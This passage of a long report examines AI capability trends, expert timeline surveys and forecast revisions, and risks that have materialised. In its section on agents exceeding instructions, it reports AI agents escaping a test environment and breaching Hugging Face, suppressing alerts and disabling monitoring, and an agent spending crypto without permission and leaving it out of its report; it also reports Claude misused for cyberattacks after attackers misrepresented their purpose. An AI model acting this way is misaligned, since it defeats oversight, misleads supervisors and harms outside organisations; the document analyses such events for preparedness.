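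One company can also speed up without the whole frontier doing so. According to a Russian news report (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)), OpenAI's version of Epoch's index rose by 16.4 points a year after August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra also works out at about 16 points a year. If the whole frontier had been moving 1.9 times as fast as before, OpenAI's rate should have been much higher. Anthropic may therefore have gained partly by catching up.

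### The hypothesis of a temporary surge

A faster trend could also be temporary. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fitted an approaching plateau about as well as exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

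That S-curve fitted the past horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison favored it in two ways. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so an error of 20 minutes counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes, as for a model with a horizon of three hours. METR uses logarithms, which measure how many times too high or too low an estimate is. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number, which makes a close fit easier. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems and said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

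Their more interesting idea was that progress has two parts that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂R)

B is the base model's ability, R is the ability that reasoning training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow an S-curve. When B slows, a rapid rise in R can keep the total growing almost exponentially for a while. They estimate that B passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that R would pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless someone made another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

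Results from later models are evidence against both versions. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which the single curve places around mid-2025. The best models then had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours on the old tasks, so that curve implies a ceiling of about three to four hours. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is above that.

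The two-part model stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. Extending that exponential from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of roughly seven hours by then. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had apparently passed seven hours months earlier, and Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is far longer.

Exponential growth may still consist of a series of S-curves, each of which needs a new discovery to start it. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change its predicted ceiling. This makes it hard to predict a plateau before it begins, and just as hard to rule one out.

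### Objections to the yardsticks

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since most employers would dismiss a worker who failed half the time. The 80% horizons are much shorter. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard mostly changes when models reach a given horizon. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

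A 50% success rate is more useful for hacking, where an attacker can often try again, than for surgery, where a surgeon can't. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Retrying helps real models less than that. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the mixed third. But a criminal with many possible targets can move on from the ones where the model always fails.

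Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Every task can be scored automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or threaten human survival. This conclusion goes too far, because the same tasks can show a change in the speed of progress even if they exaggerate what models can do at work. METR also looked at other domains, including self-driving, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found similar exponential trends with very different horizons, but cautions that many of those data are less robust.

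Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on actual research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from Epoch's index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

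A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, it would be about a year and a half behind. Naam's more serious claim is that performance on real work improves more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks support the trend more strongly. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The higher success rate on tasks twice as long suggests that the horizon at these lower success rates doubled in less than seven months, unless employees had begun giving the agents easier work. Progress on short tasks may be slower at the 80% success rate because many of the remaining failures come from unclear instructions, which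 a more capable model can't always fix.

The largest gap is in work that nobody can score automatically. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check each answer, but a computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way.

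The trend in time horizons is therefore a better guide to some risks than to others. An attacker can easily check whether a program got into a computer, so hacking belongs with the kinds of work that AI has been learning fastest. A danger that depends on months of good judgment in unfamiliar situations could arrive much later than the trend implies.

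## How experts and forecasters have moved their dates

A trend in test scores can't be used to date a danger until someone decides what score the danger requires, so most officials who want a date ask experts for one. If advanced AI tends to arrive sooner than experts expect, those officials will often start work on safeguards too late. Relying on experts' dates is much safer if they are usually about right or too early.

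By most definitions, human-level AI hasn't arrived, so forecasts of its arrival can't yet be checked directly. The evidence has to come from how experts have revised their dates and how well they predicted nearer events.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016, with almost the same questions each time. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what has been adopted. The table shows when the researchers, taken together, expected the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 50%.

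| Survey taken | Year the chance reaches 50% | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022 AI improved a great deal, but researchers brought their forecast date forward by only two years. They then brought it forward by 12 years in about 15 months. Anyone who planned around the 2022 date lost 13 years of preparation time, about one because time passed and 12 because researchers revised their forecast.

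The obvious explanation for the shift is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between those two rounds. The survey results can't confirm this, partly because AI Impacts also changed whom it asked. The 2022 round had 738 researchers from two publication venues, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 from six.

The newest figure is already old, because AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Between those dates, the best models went from tasks of about an hour to, reportedly, tasks of a working week.

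The dates also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. In the latest round they answered 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the two dates can't both be right. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

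That is a good reason not to plan around either 2042 or 2098, but a weaker reason to dismiss the shift, because both dates moved in the same direction. The date for occupations also changed most between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, from 2164 to 2116.

For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) argues that the low response rate does little to bias the results, since the invitation is vague about the topic, respondents are paid, and hardly anyone who starts the survey drops out.

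The remaining biases don't all push the date in the same direction. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample might have given an earlier date. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less than they used to. But Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These biases would have to change a lot between rounds to explain the 19-year shift since 2016.

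Publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts itself treats the survey answers as rough estimates.

### Forecasts that met their outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) forecast and debated various risks. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

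This is a bad miss, but it is only one question. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and people are much more likely to remember that one than the other 42. Judging the superforecasters fairly would require checking all their AI forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. By July 2026 an AI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had linked before. If that result meets the standard, it came about 19 years before the median date. The forecast left a 50% chance of an earlier date, so an early arrival doesn't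 by itself prove it wrong.

Both cases come from mathematics, one of the subjects where work is easy to check and AI has improved fastest. They are much weaker evidence about abilities that are harder to check, which many forecasts of human-level AI depend on.

The institute's later panel, which surveys AI experts repeatedly, mostly concerns dates that haven't arrived yet. Its median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as a "technology of the century". According to Portfolio, the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10%. Experts can also disagree widely about a single well-defined event. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard mathematical questions, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

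### Dates that moved later

Other forecasts, such as Good's and Minsky's, were too early. A planner in 1970 who believed them would have prepared for something at least half a century away.

In August 2025, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in April 2027. By July 2026, they expected it in August 2028. The expected wait had grown from about 20 months to about 25, even though 11 months had passed. Measured capabilities rose at least as fast during those months as before, so the later date probably reflects earlier overconfidence or the exact terms of the question more than any slowdown in AI.

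*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a company that automates its own AI research and loses control of the result. Its authors have since judged that events are moving more slowly than the scenario described. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had once given 2027 as his median date for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs, but he had moved that date later by the time the scenario came out. The authors meant 2027 to illustrate how an early arrival might go, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction.

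In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. AI Impacts' date of 2042 is eight years earlier, even though it is for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, which is at least as difficult. Either the two groups of respondents differ, or the wording of the question affects the answers more than the difficulty of the milestone does. Portfolio also reports that the panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

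Some risks could also arrive well before this kind of AGI does, as in Jones's hacking example.

The AI Impacts dates moved earlier in every round, which suggests that researchers were slow to react to evidence. Someone who knows that next year's date will be five years earlier than this year's ought to move the date now. But the Metaculus and Kokotajlo dates moved later, so the record supports a wide margin of error on both sides better than it supports a rule that AI always comes early.

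### When "long" became short

In *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, looked at how the debate over timelines as a whole had moved. A timeline is a forecast of how long advanced AI will take to arrive. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought it might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come in the next 30 years and thought preparing for it was a waste of effort. In 2016, one writer used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

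The meaning of "short" and "long" AI timelines has changed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has what is now a typical long timeline. He expects AI to be able to do all remote work by about 2045. In 2015, someone with that view would have been among those who wanted to prepare for advanced AI.

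This is close to the "medium term becomes the present" argument, except that here opinion about the dates has changed. If safeguards need decades of research and coordination, as some futurists thought in 2014, then the dates today's skeptics give would once have justified starting work immediately.

One reader replied that Toner's claim holds mainly for people she knows in technical circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. The reader thought both groups might be at fault, since the physicists may not know the latest AI and the AI experts may not know how hard physics is. That seems right, but if the physicists are typical, their laughter is also a reason for concern, because most of the people who would have to prepare a hospital or a power grid are also outside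 Toner's circles.

AI researchers still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

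Those shares add up to more than 100%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the researchers think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The sample is small. Nearly a quarter of respondents said AGI has already arrived, which makes the poll hard to compare with one about machines that do everything better than people.

### Whether the path to automated research is clear

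Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether AI can take over AI research through gradual improvement or still lacks something essential. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

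Seventeen of them described roughly the same sequence, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run the whole research cycle. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to the last stage through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

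There were exceptions to this split. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because much of it amounts to searching through a huge number of possible model settings, with enough computing power to try them. A PhD student thought that current language models couldn't produce ideas that change the direction of a field. Nobody can reliably recognize such an idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to have one.

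Fifteen participants drew a similar line between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. If they are right, progress could look continuous for years and then stall until AI gains one missing ability, as in the process where a single human step holds up the rest. One company researcher described such a threshold, saying that human time stops being the main limit once a model can judge and rank its own answers.

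Another way to track progress was by time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The same researcher suggested that 40-hour tasks might be about five doublings away. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached that length about a year later, but people at the leading companies still set the research priorities, so reaching it didn't show whether AI could take over that role too.

It is hard to know whose judgment to trust. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out false, but companies also attract believers and need to impress investors. Academics described a culture in which skepticism is seen as a sign of competence and talk of an intelligence explosion could get someone dismissed as a crackpot. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are therefore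 better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, and just a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, outside forecasters who rely on public models will have an increasingly outdated picture of AI capabilities.

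The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters gave 8%, which rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

### Acting on a wide range of dates

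Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their expectations over a wide range of years rather than side with short or long timelines. So many informed people disagree that anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume most of the others are wrong. Many of those people are also very uncertain themselves.

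A single date leaves out most of what a planner needs from a forecast like Kokotajlo's. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030. He gives a 10% chance that it will arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it will take more than about 25 years.

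Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to 100. Planners can still use the probabilities inside that interval, even though one so wide can hardly ever be proved wrong. It is less clear whether an outsider should give every expert equal weight, because company researchers may know more or may only be more excited.

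In July 2026 Ord listed 14 mistakes that he often sees in discussions of when advanced AI will arrive, most of which would lead people to expect it too soon. One is treating the current benchmark as the last one, even though people have often noticed another ability that AI lacked after it mastered a test. Another is extending a trend without knowing what level it has to reach. Even if time horizons keep growing exactly on trend, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. A third is assuming that computing power will keep growing at its recent rate. Part of that growth came from companies spending more and diverting existing chip production to AI, which can't go on forever.

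Ord also warns against confusing intelligence with capability. A brilliant new graduate may be cleverer than everyone at Apple but couldn't run the company, because that takes experience, relationships and trust. He thinks a superintelligent AI might similarly need six months to 20 years to do senior jobs well, depending on the job. Like slow adoption, this would delay AI's effects on the economy more than it would delay criminals' misuse of AI.

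Another mistake on the list is assuming that capabilities arrive together, which can make people too relaxed as well as too alarmed. If capabilities arrive separately, AGI may take longer than people would guess from the most impressive results, while one dangerous ability may arrive years before the rest.

Ord's list also includes mistakes in how people act on forecasts, such as treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since it probably won't clear until the AI is nearly here.

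He gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years and about a 20% chance within five. A safeguard that takes three years to build therefore has about a 10% chance of being late if people start today, and about a 20% chance if they start in two years. The delay doubles the chance of being unprepared even for someone who accepts a median of 2038 and believes that experts' dates are as likely to be too early as too late. Whether that justifies starting now depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent.

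## Risks that went from forecast to event, and how much warning they gave

Nobody can yet check how early or late the forecasts of AGI were, but some narrower dangers once called speculative have already occurred. Of the four examined here, AI-run cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions became real in 2025 and 2026. Large-scale job loss and AI help with biological weapons have not clearly arrived.

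Warning time is the time between the first credible sign of a risk and the event itself, so it depends on what counts as credible. A written argument usually comes years before a test on a real model, but it is much easier to dismiss.

### Cyberattacks run by AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned that AI would let attackers automate skilled work, such as finding weaknesses in software and tailoring phishing messages to each victim. They considered only what seemed plausible within about five years.

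An early test came six years later, when Fang and colleagues asked language models to exploit 15 security flaws on practice websites (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, February 2024). GPT-4 succeeded on 11, GPT-3.5 on one, and the open models they tried on none. A skeptic could still point out that nobody was defending the practice sites.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. It later reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported public information as secret. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers got around this by misrepresenting their purpose. Anthropic caught them by monitoring accounts, but only after the attacks had begun.

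Most of this account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check much of it. Bengio and colleagues also reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks, but they too relied on AI companies' analyses.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On September 1, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level. The two ratings came just under seven months apart, while Brundage and colleagues had thought in terms of five years. This rapid rise fits the British tests in which two models beat the earlier trend.

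### Agents that exceeded their instructions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) described how an AI system might pursue its goal by means its designers never intended. Eight years later, in September 2024, OpenAI reported a small example. During a hacking exercise, the target its model o1 was supposed to attack failed to start, and o1 got the answer through the test system itself. OpenAI called this benign, since a human technician might do something similar, but added that it had key elements of power-seeking.

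A similar incident happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

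The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The first known event of this kind had therefore gone unreported for about three months.

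OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped some of its cyber tests and riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were evidently too short to fix the problem, because on September 20 another OpenAI agent got past a restriction during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

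More incidents have come to light since. OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Little money was probably at stake, but a supervisor who relied on the report would not have known about the spending.

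On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, and counted it as one of 80 known incidents. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

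No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta and Delangue could both be right, because people had foreseen this kind of event for a decade without foreseeing its date or scale. OpenAI's reply may also help Bonta, since a problem that every major lab has identified is hard to call a surprise. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI's report blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction between agents. A company can know about each factor without expecting the combination, but an isolated test environment is supposed to contain unexpected behavior.

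### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate committee that a straightforward extrapolation of AI progress suggested a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Few warnings about AI have had such a clear deadline, which fell in July 2026 at the latest.

In January 2024, OpenAI published a test in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps of creating a biological threat. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others only the internet. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Developers nevertheless added precautionary safeguards in 2025, starting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May.

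The best evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

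This result is evidence against the idea that the models of the time could turn a novice into a capable virologist. It is much weaker evidence against smaller effects, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. A later analysis of the pooled tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

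The trial tested mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the frontier, and there seems to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models. It also can't show how much AI helps people who already have some training, and Amodei's warning wasn't limited to complete beginners.

There is no public record of a biological attack that depended on AI. Developers may have reacted to a false alarm, or they may have put safeguards in place in time. Outsiders can't tell which until somebody removes the safeguards. The safeguards have done fairly little harm so far, mainly by keeping some legitimate biologists from getting answers they need, so acting on weak evidence seems reasonable in this case.

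### Large-scale job loss

People have worried for centuries about machines taking their jobs. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (September 2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps over a decade or two. In an experiment that Noy and Zhang published in March 2023, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by about 40% and improved the results. The experiment showed that AI could change office work, but not whether employers would hire fewer people or ask the same people to write more.

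In August 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported from payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Older workers in the same jobs have done much better, and the update's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement".

Other studies find little change in the labor market as a whole. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear sign that AI had disrupted employment in the almost three years after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on the pay or hours of workers in exposed occupations.

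These findings are compatible. Suppose that young people in the most exposed jobs make up 1.5% of all workers. If 19% of them lost their jobs and none found other work, national unemployment would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide. AI may therefore be eliminating some entry-level jobs without causing a noticeable rise in unemployment.

Showing that AI caused the gap is harder. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired unusually many people, so a general slump among those companies could also explain it. The Stanford economists still found the gap when they compared workers within the same firm, which weakens that explanation. But a firm could have cut junior staff first for reasons unrelated to AI.

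The main safeguard is ordinary unemployment insurance. In the United States, people generally qualify only if they have recently earned wages, so it does little for graduates who have not found a job.

### Long notice from arguments, short notice from tests

The table puts the four cases together, with warning times up to November 2026 where the event has not happened.

| Concern | Clear early statement | Early test result | First real event | Safeguard then in place | Warning from statement | Warning from test |
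|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run cyberattacks | February 2018 | February 2024 | September 2025 | Training to refuse, account monitoring | 7 years 7 months | 19 months |
| Agents exceeding their instructions | June 2016 | September 2024 | July 2026 (or April, on later disclosures) | Isolated test environment | 10 years 1 month | 22 months |
| Help with biological weapons | July 2023 | January 2024 | None known | Extra safeguards on some models since May 2025 | Over 3 years so far | Almost 3 years so far |
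| Large-scale job loss | September 2013 | March 2023 | None yet, but a gap for young workers | Unemployment insurance | Over 13 years so far | Over 3 years so far |

In the two cases that became real, the early statements came more than seven years before the event, and the first test on a real model came less than two years before it. If an adequate safeguard took three years to build, as in the earlier example, one started at the first test would have been finished 17 months after the cyberattack and 14 months after the attack on Hugging Face.

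The written warnings were early enough but vague. In 2016 nobody could have built the right test environment for the agents of 2026, because nobody knew what those agents would be like. The tests gave engineers something specific to work on, but their results were easy to play down. OpenAI, for example, described o1's behavior as benign.

Four cases can't establish a rule, and the starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. Counting older writing on machines that disobey, for example, could add decades to the warning time for agents. The AI-run cyberattack came about two and a half years after the end of the five-year period that Brundage and colleagues considered, so it did not arrive sooner than they thought plausible, and people were still not ready despite the extra time.

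### Whether there can be a fire alarm

One explanation for such delays is that people wait for a signal that makes it respectable to act. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argued that no such signal will come for AGI. It began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care.

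In Yudkowsky's view, the students feared looking foolish more than they doubted the smoke. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He expects every sign of approaching AGI to be open to argument. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, not that machines were close to general intelligence.

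Yudkowsky argued that experts can't provide the missing warning, because a breakthrough looks far off until somebody sees how to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One said that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the bag because it is too large", in which the reader must work out what "it" means. The best scores were then 50 to 60%, and a few months later they reached about 70%.

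A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the successful one, the expected wait is 20 rolls. But there is about a 23% chance of a 1 within the next five rolls, and a forecast like that lets people prepare for an event without any sign that it is near. Unlike with the die, researchers can also measure some of AI's progress.

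Grace (2021) agreed with much of this but doubted that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described, even for fires. People often ignore them. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in its restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Everyone else in the eight-floor building escaped.

Grace thinks concern about a danger usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. Fear of looking scared slows this down but doesn't stop it. A summary of her argument in *Beyond fire alarms* points out that people took precautions against climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons, even though there was no single moment at which worry about any of them became acceptable.

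The summer of 2026 looks more like Grace's account. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei called for companies to pace frontier development, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed. President Trump rejected new guardrails, then signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies later that month. People did far more than they had about o1 in 2024, but they disagreed about what the attack meant. Yudkowsky could reply that he predicted this disagreement. For preparation, it matters more whether gradual concern can grow as fast as the danger, and Grace herself admits that the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

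### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, whose survey of AI scientists appeared earlier, proposed four warning signs in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air: AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars at human level, AI doctors, and AI that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When one of these signs appeared, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

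Etzioni's warning sign for conversation has clearly appeared. He had asked Amazon's Alexa what to do about a trophy too large for his bag, and it didn't know. Current chatbots handle such questions easily. In a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a human persona. They judged the model to be the human 73% of the time.

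Self-driving cars have partly met Etzioni's standard. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and the company's researchers found far fewer serious crashes over 57 million miles than they would expect from human drivers. But the cars operate only in chosen areas, and people help them remotely when they get stuck. AI doctors are further away. Google researchers reported in 2025 that their system AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than primary-care doctors in text conversations with actors, but Etzioni wanted AI that could do all of a doctor's work.

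Etzioni's canary about learning problems is the hardest to judge. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents chose their own questions within a research area, which is close to what he described. But people at the leading companies still set the overall research priorities, so someone could reasonably say that this warning sign hasn't appeared yet.

No government or company appears to have tied any action to Etzioni's list. ChatGPT prompted a response, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park that led to the *International AI Safety Report*. But according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI added further mechanisms for stopping dangerous tasks, and a round-the-clock response team, only after the attack on Hugging Face, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. There may still be ample time before human-level AI, as Etzioni expected, but people have so far used little of that time to build off-switches.

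*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point reply from 2020, points out this weakness. It agrees that AI able to do a doctor's whole job would mean that human-level AI was close, but argues that this canary would give too little warning, because preparing might take many years. It compares waiting for such a sign to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic starts spreading.

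### Choosing earlier signs

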